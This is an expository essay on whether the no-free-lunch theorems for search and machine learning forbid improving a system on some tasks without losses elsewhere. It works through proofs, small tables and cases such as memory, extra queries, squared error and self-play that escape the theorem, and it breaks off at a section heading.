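# Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out improving a system on some tasks without making it worse on others?

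## The no-free-lunch theorem and the argument drawn from it

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about search, optimization and machine learning. They apply to methods that look for a good solution by trying one possibility after another, and to methods that predict new cases from old ones. The theorems state that, within each kind, all methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem. The name refers to the saying that there is no such thing as a free lunch, because a method that does better than average on some problems does worse than average on others.

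David Wolpert published the first of these theorems, for machine learning, in 1996. Wolpert and Macready (1997) published the version for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. That paper had been cited more than 10,000 times by the summer of 2020, according to Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* Whitley and Watson, in *Complexity Theory and the No Free Lunch Theorem*, trace the idea to a 1991 remark by Greg Rawlins that a method meant to optimize any possible function can be expected to do no better than random search over the space of all functions.

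The no-free-lunch theorem seems to imply that improving any system on some tasks must make it worse on others. If adding Y to a system X makes it better at some tasks, and all methods perform equally well overall, then X+Y must be worse than X at other tasks. Whether this inference is sound depends on what "task", "method" and "score" mean in the theorem, where all three are defined more narrowly than in ordinary speech.

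### Tasks, queries and scores

Whitley and Watson describe an industrial process, such as papermaking, in which temperature and pressure can be adjusted and the result that matters is the cost of the paper. Each pair of settings is a candidate solution, or candidate, and the cost is its value. A *task*, also called an objective function in the literature, is a function that gives a value to every candidate. Two paper mills are different tasks if the same settings lead to different costs, for example because one mill has older machinery.

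The theorem assumes finitely many candidates and values, which is always the case on a digital computer. If both controls run from 0.00 to 99.99 in steps of 0.01, each has 10,000 settings and the mill has 100 million candidates. With $n$ candidates and $k$ possible values there are $k^n$ tasks, because each candidate can have any value regardless of the others. With 100 possible costs, there are $100^{100{,}000{,}000}$ tasks, a 1 followed by 200 million zeros. In nearly all of them the costs form no pattern, so the cost at one setting doesn't help predict the cost at the next.

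The mill's operator does not know the function. To evaluate a candidate, the operator must *query* it: set the controls, run the process, and read off the cost. Computer scientists call this "black-box" search because no other information about the task is available. A *search method* is a rule that chooses the next candidate to query from the candidates and values seen so far. Many popular techniques fit this description. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) lists genetic algorithms, which breed new candidates from successful old ones, and simulated annealing, which moves between candidates and gradually becomes less likely to accept worse ones. A technique that uses the slope of the function does not fit, since a black box gives only values. Wolpert and Macready also exclude branch-and-bound methods, which rely on the costs of partial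 solutions.

A search method is *non-repeating* if it never queries the same candidate twice. The theorem covers only such methods, but Igel notes in *No Free Lunch Theorems* that any method becomes non-repeating if it keeps a table of what it has already tried. A *score* is any number computed only from the values the method has seen, in the order it saw them. The lowest cost after 100 queries is a score, and so is the number of queries before the cost first drops below some threshold. Running time is not a score, and Igel points out that it makes no difference to the score whether a method reads its next candidate off a fixed list or runs a complex simulation to pick it.

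### The theorem of 1997

Fix the candidates, the possible values and the number of queries $m$. Then take the *uniform average* of a score, that is, an average in which every possible task counts equally. Wolpert and Macready proved that this average is the same for all non-repeating search methods, whichever score one uses. Their formula is

$$\sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) \;=\; \sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2).$$

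Here $f$ runs over all tasks, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are any two methods, and $d_m^y$ is one particular list of $m$ values. $P$ is the probability that the method produces this list when it makes $m$ queries on task $f$. If the methods are deterministic, this probability is either 1 or 0, so each side of the equation counts the tasks on which a method produces the list, and the count is the same for $a_1$ and $a_2$. The result also holds for methods that make random choices.

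A score depends on nothing but the list, so what is true of every list is true of every score. Write $s(f, X)$ for the score of X on task $f$, with higher scores better. If X and X+Y are both methods of the right kind, then

$$\sum_{f} s(f, X) \;=\; \sum_{f} s(f, X{+}Y).$$

Igel adds that, for methods without random choices, every statistic of the scores over all tasks is the same, including the variance, not just the average.

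This goes against most people's expectations, as an example from Wolpert and Macready shows. Suppose the goal is to find the highest point of a function. Hill climbing moves from each candidate to its best neighbour, and hill descending moves to its worst. Averaged over all possible tasks, hill climbing does no better than hill descending or than picking candidates at random.

What interests people who reason about improvement is a consequence of the equation. In the words of Wolpert and Macready, "any elevated performance over one class of problems is offset" by performance over another class. Wolpert's later account has a formula for this. Pick any set $B$ of tasks. A method's total score inside $B$ equals a constant minus its total score outside $B$, and the constant is the same for every method. Subtract the equation for X from the equation for X+Y and the constant drops out:

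$$\sum_{f \in B} \big[s(f, X{+}Y) - s(f, X)\big] \;=\; \sum_{f \notin B} \big[s(f, X) - s(f, X{+}Y)\big].$$

The left side is what X+Y gains inside the set, and the right side is what it loses outside. The two totals are equal, but the number of tasks won and lost can differ. In an early technical report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* (1995), Wolpert and Macready wrote that if one algorithm wins on some functions, there must, "loosely speaking", be exactly as many others where it loses. In 2020 Wolpert added the missing condition that each win and loss has to be weighted by its size.

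X+Y *dominates* X on a set of tasks if it does better on at least one and worse on none. Since gains and losses cancel over all tasks, no non-repeating method dominates another on the set of all tasks. The theorem rules out what Igel calls a "fantasy algorithm", which does a little better than random search on every task.

### An example with three candidates

The smallest interesting case has three candidates, a, b and c, each with the value 0 or 1, which makes $2^3 = 8$ tasks. The label 010 means the task in which a is 0, b is 1 and c is 0. A method may make two queries, and its score is the best value it finds. X queries a and then b. The addition Y changes the second query to c, so X+Y queries a and then c.

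| Task (values of a, b, c) | X finds (a, b) | Score of X | X+Y finds (a, c) | Score of X+Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | tie |
| 001 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | X+Y |
| 010 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | X |
| 011 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | tie |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | tie |
| 101 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | tie |
| 110 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | tie |
| 111 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | tie |
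| Total | | 6 | | 6 | |

Each method scores 6 out of 8. X+Y wins only on 001, X wins only on 010, and the other six tasks are ties. The columns of values also illustrate the full theorem. Each of the four possible lists of two values (0 then 0, 0 then 1, 1 then 0, 1 then 1) comes up on exactly two tasks under X and exactly two under X+Y, though not on the same two. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, express this as a pairing in which, for any task where one method reaches a certain score, there is a task where the other method reaches it. For example, X+Y achieves the same result on 001 as X does on 010.

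A more elaborate Y would not change the total. If the method queries a first, then c when a is 0 and b when a is 1, it still scores 6. A different scoring rule changes where each method wins, but the totals stay equal. If the score is the sum of the values found instead of the best one, the original X+Y wins on 001 and 101, X wins on 010 and 110, and both total 8.

### The argument

With these terms one can write out the inference from the theorem to the price of improvement.

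1. Any two non-repeating search methods have the same uniform average over all tasks.
2. X and X+Y are both non-repeating search methods.
3. The tasks in question form a set to which the theorem applies.
4. So any gain of X+Y over X on some of these tasks is offset by a loss on others.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 is a proved theorem, so any objection has to be to premise 2, premise 3 or the word "offset".

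The claim that X and X+Y are both search methods (premise 2) requires that they have the same number of queries available and that Y bring in information about the task at hand only through queries. A habit such as "try c before b" meets the second condition, even if it comes from long experience, but a tip from someone who has already seen the values does not. The claim about the set of tasks (premise 3) is certainly true when the set contains every possible task and all count equally. Wolpert and Macready knew in 1997 that it also holds in other cases. For example, the averages agree if each candidate's value is drawn independently from the same distribution, even when some values are much more likely than others. So it is not enough to object that some tasks occur more often than others in the world.

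People draw two different conclusions from the word "offset". The weak conclusion is that X+Y does worse on at least one of all the tasks. The strong conclusion is that X+Y suffers an equally important loss on tasks that somebody cares about. Only the strong conclusion would give anyone a reason to hesitate before adopting Y. AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* mentions the use of the theorem to argue against the possibility of fully general intelligence, and that argument would also need the strong conclusion.

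The theorem establishes only the weak conclusion. In the example, X+Y's success on 001 is offset by its failure on 010. If nobody will ever face 010, that failure has no practical effect, and X+Y dominates X on the seven remaining tasks. McDermott calls the problems that people would like their algorithms to solve "problems of interest". The theorem guarantees that a good method does worse than random search on some tasks, but it doesn't show that these tasks are among the problems of interest, as the strong conclusion requires.

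McDermott also cautions that a method that beats random search on some set of tasks must lose to it on average over the others, but need not lose on each of them. He expects most of the others to be ties, because most tasks have no structure that could help or mislead a method.

Even people who know the theorem well can easily slip from the weak claim to the strong one. *No Free Lunch*, Strauss and Balasubramanian's commentary on the 1997 paper for the Santa Fe Institute's press, argues that showing an algorithm to be superior on a set of tests also shows that it underperforms on average over all problems outside the set. That is correct. If 001 is the test set, X averages 6/7 on the seven other tasks and X+Y only 5/7. But the commentary then concludes that anyone who claims a better algorithm based on such tests is "actually proving it's worse", which does not follow. The two methods are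 equal over all eight tasks. Over the seven, the whole deficit of X+Y comes from task 010, and whether that makes it the worse method to use depends on how often 010 turns up.

If task 001 comes up with probability $p$ and task 010 with probability $q$, the expected advantage of X+Y over X is $p - q$, because the two methods tie on every other task. The uniform average sets both probabilities to 1/8, so the advantage is zero. Wolpert is emphatic that the theorems are not an argument for choosing these probabilities. He uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing methods, not as a description of the world.

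He is equally firm that dropping the uniformity assumption settles nothing by itself. If real tasks are not uniformly distributed, $p$ and $q$ probably differ, but we still don't know which is larger, so we don't know whether Y helps or hurts.

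## Why no search method can beat another everywhere without losing somewhere

In the example with three candidates, X and X+Y tied at 6 out of 8. They would tie with any number of candidates, because when every possible task counts equally, the values a method has seen carry no information about the candidates it has not queried.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this with dice in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*. One person makes up a function by rolling a die once for each input and writing down the result as the output. A second person has to guess the output for one input. The first person offers two hints, each the output for a different input, but neither helps because the rolls were independent.

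Picking a task at random from all possible tasks is the same as rolling a fair die to set each candidate's cost. Suppose the operator of the paper mill has tried ten neighbouring settings and found them all cheap. In a real mill, this would be a good reason to expect the next setting along to be cheap too. But among all possible tasks that match those ten readings, as many have a cost of 1 at the next setting as have a cost of 100.

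### The proof

Suppose a search method makes no random choices and never tries the same candidate twice. With $n$ candidates and $k$ possible values, there are $k^n$ tasks. For any list of $m$ values, $y_1, \dots, y_m$, we can count the tasks on which the first $m$ candidates the method tries have exactly these values, in this order.

The method has no information about the task before its first query, so it starts with the same candidate, $x_1$, on every task. This candidate has the value $y_1$ in one out of every $k$ tasks, which leaves $k^{n-1}$ tasks.

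On all of these remaining tasks the method has seen the same thing, so it makes the same second query, $x_2$. Because the method never repeats itself, $x_2$ is a new candidate, and its value can be anything regardless of the value of $x_1$. So $x_2$ has the value $y_2$ in one out of every $k$ of the remaining tasks, which leaves $k^{n-2}$. Each further query divides the number by $k$ again, and after $m$ queries

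$$\#\{f : \text{X sees } y_1, \dots, y_m \text{ on } f\} \;=\; k^{\,n-m}.$$

X does not appear on the right side, so X+Y gets the list on the same number of tasks, even though it may query other candidates and use the results differently to choose the next one. In the example, $n = 3$, $k = 2$ and $m = 2$, so the number is 2, and each of the four possible lists did come up on two tasks.

Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction, showing that if it holds for $m$ queries, it also holds for $m+1$. They explain that summing over all tasks removes any connection between how well a method has done so far and how well it will do next.

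The proof also shows why the theorem needs its conditions. If the method could repeat a query, $x_2$ might equal $x_1$, and its value would already be known. In the example, a method that queries candidate a twice scores only 4 out of 8. If the method had outside information about the task, it could make different second queries on tasks that have looked the same so far, and the tasks would no longer divide evenly.

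For all methods to tie, the task must also stay the same during the search, or change in ways that the averaging covers. Wolpert and Macready have a second theorem for tasks that change after each query. Averaged over every way the task could change, all methods tie again, apart from their first query. But they may not tie if the task changes in one particular way. Suppose that after each query all the values move one candidate to the right. A method that also moves one candidate to the right each time will get the same value over and over, while other methods get new values.

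### Methods that use chance

Many search methods, including simulated annealing, make random choices. *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms* (Radcliffe and Surry, 1995), an early statement of the theorem for search, covers these methods too. A computer generates its "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. Once the seed is fixed, the method makes no random choices, so the proof applies to it. Whatever the method and seed, the probability of seeing a particular list of $m$ values on a task drawn at random is $k^{n-m}/k^n = 1/k^m$, so averaging over the seeds doesn't change it. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) gives the theorem in this form, stating that the observed values have the same probability distribution for all algorithms.

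Random choices can still make the gains and losses on individual tasks smaller. Suppose a method queries a and then tosses a coin to decide between b and c. Its expected score is 1/2 on each of tasks 001 and 010, whereas X scores 0 on 001 and 1 on 010. Both methods have the same total across all tasks, which is 6.

### The same scores in a different order

For methods without random choices, the proof yields more than equal averages. Let both methods continue until they have queried all $n$ candidates. The number of tasks for each complete list is then $k^0 = 1$, so each list comes from exactly one task. This means that for every task $f$ there is exactly one task, call it $\sigma(f)$, on which X+Y sees the same complete list as X sees on $f$. Since a score depends only on the list,

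$$s(\sigma(f), X{+}Y) \;=\; s(f, X) \quad \text{for every task } f.$$

No two tasks have the same partner, so across all tasks X and X+Y get the same scores in a different order. This holds for every way of scoring and every number of queries.

Radcliffe and Surry reach this result by relabelling the candidates. If X queries a first and X+Y queries c first, they build a partner task in which c has the value that $f$ has at a. They match the second query, the third and so on in the same way, so the partner task has the same values as $f$, at different candidates.

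They also give an example with three candidates, each with the value 0 or 1. Each of three methods queries the candidates in its own fixed order. A method's score is the number of queries it needs to find the lowest value, so lower is better. In the table below, each method is named after its order.

| Task (values of a, b, c) | Order a, b, c | Order b, c, a | Order c, a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
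| 001 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 110 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Each column contains five 1s, two 2s and one 3, but the orders don't all win equally often against each other. The order b, c, a beats a, b, c on three tasks and loses on two, though one of those losses is by two queries. By the same count, c, a, b beats b, c, a, and a, b, c beats c, a, b, as in rock-paper-scissors, so counting wins can't establish which of the three is best.

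The reordering gives a short proof that neither system can do better than the other on one task without doing worse on another. Suppose X+Y does at least as well as X on every task. Then, for any pass mark, X+Y passes on every task on which X passes. But the two columns contain the same scores, so both systems pass on the same number of tasks, and therefore on exactly the same tasks. This is true for every pass mark, so X+Y has the same score as X on every task and does better on none.

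Equal totals already lead to this conclusion, but the reordering also lets us count the losses. For any pass mark, the number of tasks that Y turns from a fail into a pass equals the number it turns from a pass into a fail. If passing means finding the lowest value within two queries, the order a, b, c fails only on 110 and the order b, c, a fails only on 011. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, state the theorem in this form, where any two methods get any given score on the same number of tasks. This holds even if the scores can be ranked but not meaningfully added.

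So the weak form of the argument holds for any two non-repeating search methods with the same number of queries and no outside information. If one does better than the other on some task, it does worse on at least one other task. This is true however likely each task is, because a single loss on any possible task is enough to prevent dominance over the whole set.

The proof also shows that if Y helps on some task, it must hurt on at least one other task made by rearranging the first task's values among the candidates. For the mill, this would be a mill with the same 100 million costs attached to different settings. In most such rearrangements, neighbouring settings have unrelated costs.

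### Prediction from examples

Wolpert (1996) proved the version for machine learning in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Here the system receives *training data*, which are inputs with their correct outputs, instead of choosing queries. It then has to predict the outputs for other inputs. The *target function* is the true relation between inputs and outputs. If all target functions count equally, any two learning methods have the same average error on inputs outside the training data.

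*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the central step by counting. If there are $n$ inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and the training data covers $m$ of the inputs, then $k^{n-m}$ target functions fit the data. For any input outside the data, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions give each possible output. So whatever a method predicts for that input, it is right for one in $k$ of the functions that fit.

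In their example, the inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 18, and the training data show that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Most people would say that 0 goes to 0, assuming that every number goes to itself. But the function $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, computed modulo 19, fits the data equally well and sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and they are split evenly among the 19 possible outputs for 0, with about 15 quintillion giving each one.

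The same reordering happens with prediction methods. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and predicts, from the previous days alone, whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method is right on all three days in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three histories and wrong every time in one. This is because each history gives a method a different pattern of right and wrong predictions, and there are only 8 patterns. Any two methods therefore have the same list of error counts in a different order, so neither can do better in one history without doing worse in another.

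The theorem depends on counting only inputs outside the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also describe a case in which bowls have three features (hot or cold, bright or dull, smelly or not), giving 8 kinds of bowl and 256 possible target functions. The training data cover 6 kinds. One method always predicts "tasty", while another remembers the 6 known answers and predicts "tasty" for the other 2. If all 8 kinds count, the method with a memory does better on 252 of the 256 target functions and equally well on the other 4. If only the 2 unseen kinds count, the methods perform identically. Wolpert compares this restriction to the ban on repeated queries in search, since under both a method gets no credit for what it has already seen. Most of learning theory does count the inputs in the training data, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, so its results can favour one method over another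 without contradicting the theorem.

The result also depends on how one measures error. It holds when a prediction counts only as right or wrong, but Wolpert found that some methods are better than others on average under squared error. Schurz argues in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that the condition Wolpert's theorem places on measures of error is too strong.

Wolpert's best-known illustration uses cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the training data, tests each method on it and adopts the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation runs the same tests but adopts the method that does worst. Both procedures turn training data into predictions, so the theorem applies to both as learning methods, and they do equally well when averaged over all target functions.

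Ebtekar and colleagues prove that experience with earlier problems does not help show which methods to trust here, because learning from earlier problems is itself a learning problem. Even if someone has learned the complete target functions of many earlier problems, every possible target function for the next problem remains equally likely. In their example, each creature in a population is born with a fixed function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures that give the right output survive. After three days, all the survivors have the right outputs for 4, 8 and 11. But if the original population contained every function in equal numbers, only one in 19 survivors will pass a test on a new input on the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first.

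Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the conclusion that all learning methods are equally good. They argue that giving every target function the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In the example of the creatures, no amount of selection from that starting population makes the survivors any better at new inputs. This is a strong objection to treating the equal averages as a forecast of how well methods will do in practice. It does not affect the result about dominance, which needs no probabilities. Each of the 128 ways of predicting the oatmeal still has one history in which it is wrong every day, however unlikely that history is.

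## Additions that help on every problem: saved queries, extra resources and other scores

Many useful additions break one of the theorem's conditions, for example by preventing repeated queries, allowing extra ones or supplying outside information. The system with the addition can then do better than the original on some tasks without doing worse on any, even if the set of tasks contains every possible one.

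### Memory

This example again has three candidates, each with the value 0 or 1. X makes two queries, picks a candidate at random each time, and keeps no record of its first pick. One time in three it picks the same candidate twice and wastes the second query. The addition Y is a memory that prevents this, so X+Y makes its second pick from the two candidates it hasn't tried. The score is the best value found, so the expected score on a task is the chance of finding a 1.

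| Candidates with the value 1 | Number of tasks | Expected score of X | Expected score of X+Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 3 | 5/9 | 2/3 |
| Two | 3 | 8/9 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over all 8 tasks | | 0.667 | 0.75 |

If only one candidate is good, X misses it with probability 2/3 on each query, so it misses on both queries with probability 4/9. X+Y leaves out one of the three candidates, so it misses the good one with probability 1/3. The memory helps on six of the eight tasks and hurts on none, so X+Y dominates X on the set of all tasks.

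This doesn't contradict the theorem, because X repeats queries and the theorem covers only methods that don't. Wolpert lets such methods "try again" whenever they pick a candidate they have already seen, since he is interested only in how well they choose new ones. In effect, he gives every method a memory before the comparison starts. The improvement is also limited, because every non-repeating method averages 0.75 with two queries. Once Y has removed the repeats, any further change to the order of the queries brings losses as well as gains.

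Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, treat a repeated query as the query of a new candidate that is a copy of the old one. In the example, adding a copy of candidate a makes four candidates, which would normally give 16 tasks. But the copy always has the same value as a, so only 8 can occur. In the other 8, querying the copy would reveal something new. Without those tasks, the gains and losses of different methods no longer have to cancel.

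They also compare a randomly chosen method that never repeats a query with a randomly chosen method that sometimes does. The non-repeating method has an expected score at least as high on any set of tasks, however likely each task is, because it tries more distinct candidates, on average, in the same number of queries. This holds for any score, such as the best value found, that depends only on which distinct values the method has found and never falls when it finds more of them.

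The words "randomly chosen" matter here, because a hill climber that sometimes retraces its steps may still do very well in a real paper mill, where neighbouring settings have similar costs. Marshall and Hinton nevertheless predict that a repeating method that beats random non-repeating search on one set of problems will probably lose to it on a second set if nobody knows how the two sets are related, though they accept that people rarely know so little. The predicted loss comes entirely from wasted queries, not from the earlier success, so a memory of past queries would remove it.

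Such a memory can be very small. A method that works through a fixed list of candidates only has to store its place in the list, which takes 27 bits for the mill's 100 million settings. A method that chooses its next query based on earlier results usually needs to store more.

Repeats can also be hard to notice. Many methods search through codes that stand for candidates, and two codes may stand for the same one, so a method that never repeats a code can still repeat a candidate. Igel and Toussaint's analysis concluded that all methods remain equal on average when codes overlap in this way. Marshall and Hinton reply that this analysis covers only methods that never repeat a candidate, so it doesn't settle the matter.

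Repeating a query is sometimes the best choice. Suppose the score is the sum of the values from both queries, as it would be for a mill that has to sell whatever it makes during the trials. X queries a and then b. Y adds the rule "if a has the value 1, query a again". X+Y now scores 2 instead of 1 on tasks 100 and 101, and the same as X on the other six, so the total rises from 8 to 10. A well-known problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. Wolpert and Macready note in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005) that the theorem need not apply to it, because the gambler may return to the same machine.

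### More queries

An extra query can't hurt a system that keeps its best result. With three candidates, suppose X queries a and b, and Y adds a query of c. X+Y succeeds on task 001, where X fails, and both get the same result on the other seven tasks, so the number of tasks solved rises from 6 to 7.

The effect is large when the budget is small compared with the number of candidates. If the mill has 100 possible costs and every possible task counts equally, each new query has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the lowest possible cost. A method with 100 queries finds it on 63% of tasks and a method with 200 queries on 87%, whatever order they try the candidates in.

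For X+Y to dominate X, it must still make every query that X would have made. With four candidates, a method that queries b, c and d succeeds on 14 of the 16 tasks, while one that queries only a and b succeeds on 12. But when a is the only good candidate, the first method fails and the second succeeds. So a bigger budget raises the average success rate over all tasks, but a system that also changes its search order can still do worse on some of them. An extra query can also lower the score if the score is the average of the values found, or the last value.

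### Computing time and outside information

The theorem compares methods by the number of queries they make, regardless of how long they take to choose them. Suppose that each trial at the mill takes an hour and that X calculates for another hour before each one, so it makes 50 queries in 100 hours. If Y is a computer that makes the calculation almost instant, X+Y makes the same choices in half the time and completes 100 queries in those 100 hours. It does at least as well as X on every task. Averaged over all tasks, its chance of finding the lowest possible cost is 63%, compared with 39% for X.

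By the same arithmetic, an addition that calculates for longer worsens average performance over the set of all tasks. It leaves time for fewer queries, and the extra calculation can't improve the choice of what to query, because the values already seen carry no information about the rest. Marshall and Hinton recommend a pass through the list of candidates as a benchmark, since it never repeats a query and needs hardly any computation. On tasks with a pattern, a longer calculation may well be worth the lost queries.

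The theorem also assumes that the system sees only the values it has queried, but in practice people often know more. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and all the distances between them are available before the search begins. Wolpert observes that people often ignore this information and use the same search method for every list of cities. An addition that uses the distances to rule out some routes in advance draws on information that the theorem leaves out.

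A reliable gauge has the same effect in the example with three candidates. Suppose Y displays the value of c before the first query. X+Y queries c if that value is 1, and otherwise queries a and b as X does. It then succeeds on 001, where X fails, and does no worse than X on any other task. But the gauge has to be right on every task. If it always displayed a 1, X+Y would always query c and then a, so it would fail on 010, where X succeeds.

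### When the total cost is fixed

The comparisons so far leave out the money and time that the additions take in practice. Those resources could have gone to X instead, so a fair comparison may have to give X the same total budget.

If Y only adds an extra query, a fixed total budget removes its advantage, because both systems then get the same number of queries and the theorem applies again. If the gauge costs as much as a query, X can spend that money on querying c instead, so the gauge gives an advantage only if it costs less than a query.

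Suppose the memory costs as much as one query, so that for the same money X can make three random picks, with possible repeats, while X+Y makes two picks without repeats. If one candidate is good, X finds it with probability 19/27 and X+Y with probability 18/27. If two are good, X succeeds with probability 26/27 and X+Y always does. Each system is ahead by 1/27 on three of the tasks, so X+Y no longer matches or beats X on every task, and both average exactly 0.75. The exact tie is a coincidence, since the theorem doesn't cover methods that can repeat queries. If the memory costs less than a query, as it usually would when each query means running a paper mill, X+Y has the higher average for the same money.

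An addition that helps on every task when its extra resources aren't counted may therefore help on only some tasks once X gets an equal budget. The right comparison depends on whether the resources that Y uses were available to X. For example, buying a faster computer doesn't reduce the number of trials X gets if nobody would have spent the money on more trials.

### Squared error

A system that makes predictions can improve on every task by changing how it hedges its guesses. Suppose that the correct output is always 0 or 1 and the score is the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. X tosses a coin and predicts 0 or 1. Whatever the truth is, its squared error is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, so its expected error is 0.5. Y replaces the coin toss with a constant prediction of 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether the truth is 0 or 1. X+Y therefore has half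 the expected error of X on every possible target function.

This works for any random prediction. If $G$ is the prediction and $y$ the truth, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G-y)^2\big] \;=\; \big(\mathbb{E}[G]-y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(G).$$

Predicting the average of $G$ instead of $G$ itself removes the variance and leaves the rest of the error unchanged. For the coin toss, the variance is 0.25, which equals the improvement. The formula doesn't depend on $y$, so the change does no harm on any target function.

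However, always predicting 0.5 does not dominate every other method. A method that always predicts 0 has no error when the truth is 0 and an error of 1 when the truth is 1. Its average error over the two cases is 0.5, which is worse than the average for always predicting 0.5, but it does better whenever the truth is 0.

Wolpert (1996) described differences of this kind in *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, a companion to the no-free-lunch theorem for learning. The theorem requires a measure of error under which every prediction has the same average error over all possible truths. Schurz reports that Wolpert calls such a measure a "homogeneous" loss function. Counting predictions as right or wrong meets this condition, because with two possible outputs any guess is right in half the cases. Squared error does not meet it, because a prediction in the middle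 of the range is never very far from the truth, which lowers its average error.

But this advantage comes from predicting values nearer the middle, not from learning which input should get which value. In the 1995 working paper behind these results, Wolpert showed that even under squared error, any method does as well on average as a "randomized" version of itself. Suppose a method studies the training data and predicts 0, 0.5 and 1 for three new inputs. If someone shuffles those predictions among the inputs, the average error over all target functions stays the same.

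### Self-play

In co-evolution, a search tests candidates against each other instead of giving each a fixed value. Researchers have used it to develop programs for checkers and backgammon. In one form, self-play, a system plays practice games to choose a strategy for a "champion", which then faces an outside opponent. Wolpert and Macready proved that some self-play methods are better than others on average over all possible games.

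In their example, the champion has two moves and the opponent has two possible replies to each. Each of the four combinations gives the champion a payoff of either 1/2 or 1, so there are 16 possible games. A move's value is the lower of its two payoffs, because the opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the champion. Suppose the practice consists of two queries, which test each move once against the second reply. The champion then has to commit to one move.

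The table compares three rules for choosing a move. The first picks the move that did better during practice, the second always picks move 1, and the third picks the move that did worse. In a tie, all three pick move 1.

| Payoffs seen for moves 1 and 2 | Number of games | Picks the better move | Always picks move 1 | Picks the worse move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
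| 1/2 and 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1/2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average over all 16 games | | 0.6875 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |

A move that has paid 1/2 in practice can't be worth more than 1/2. A move that has paid 1 may also be worth only 1/2, if the other reply is bad, but it can't be worth less. So picking the move that paid more in practice dominates both of the other rules on the set of all 16 games. If X always picks move 1 and Y makes it use the practice results, X+Y does better than X in two games and worse in none.

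The theorem doesn't apply because the champion's score can depend on a reply the system never queried, whereas in ordinary search the score depends only on the values seen. Also, some combinations of worth are more common than others even when all 16 games count equally. Both moves are worth 1/2 in 9 games, and both are worth 1 in only one.

What a system practises also affects its score. Wolpert and Macready compare a search that tries every reply to a single move with a search that tries one reply to each of many moves. Suppose there are ten moves, ten replies to each, payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ten queries. By their formulas, a champion with no practice gets 0.091 on average, one that has tried a single reply to each move gets 0.100, and one that has tried every reply to one move gets 0.123. Trying every reply to one move is better only on average, and in some games the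 broader search does better.

The free lunch remains when the opponent knows only some of the payoffs, a case Wolpert and Macready also consider. If the champion has seen a payoff of 1/2 for move 1 and 1 for move 2, choosing move 2 is better by 1/4 on average, whether the opponent knows all four payoffs or only one. They add that the original theorem still holds for co-evolution in nature, as long as the same situation never recurs exactly, because no champion has to face a separate test afterwards.

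Ewert and Marks (2017), in *Conservation of Information in Coevolutionary Searches*, accept that these free lunches exist but dispute their significance. They argue that a query in self-play reveals only part of a candidate's value. If one query revealed all the replies to a move, the theorem would apply again, and all non-repeating methods would tie. They also prove that for any method using partial queries, some method using the same number of full queries does at least as well.

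One of their examples is a search for an insecticide that kills nine kinds of pest. There are eight formulas, so a complete set of tests would have 72 entries. But a tester who drops each formula after its first failure needs only 22 tests to grade all eight. In another version there are ten pests, and each formula has a 50% chance of killing each one. With the same stopping rule, a hundred single tests are about as useful as 51 complete examinations of a formula.

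Ewert and Marks conclude that co-evolution can't solve hard problems without prior knowledge, and their comparison with full queries supports that. The comparison doesn't show that the stopping rule has a hidden drawback. If complete examinations aren't available, a tester who adopts the rule reaches the same grades with the same number of tests or fewer, whatever the formulas are like. As with memory, the improvement comes from leaving out queries that couldn't have changed the result. Ewert and Marks also cite a theorem by Woodward and Neil which implies that once all methods stop testing as early as possible, the order in which they consider candidates makes no difference on average.

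In *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, Service and Tauritz (2008) still considered it an open question which other kinds of co-evolution have free lunches. They proposed classifying co-evolutionary methods by the type of solution they look for, and gave a new example of a free lunch.

### Several goals and head-to-head comparison

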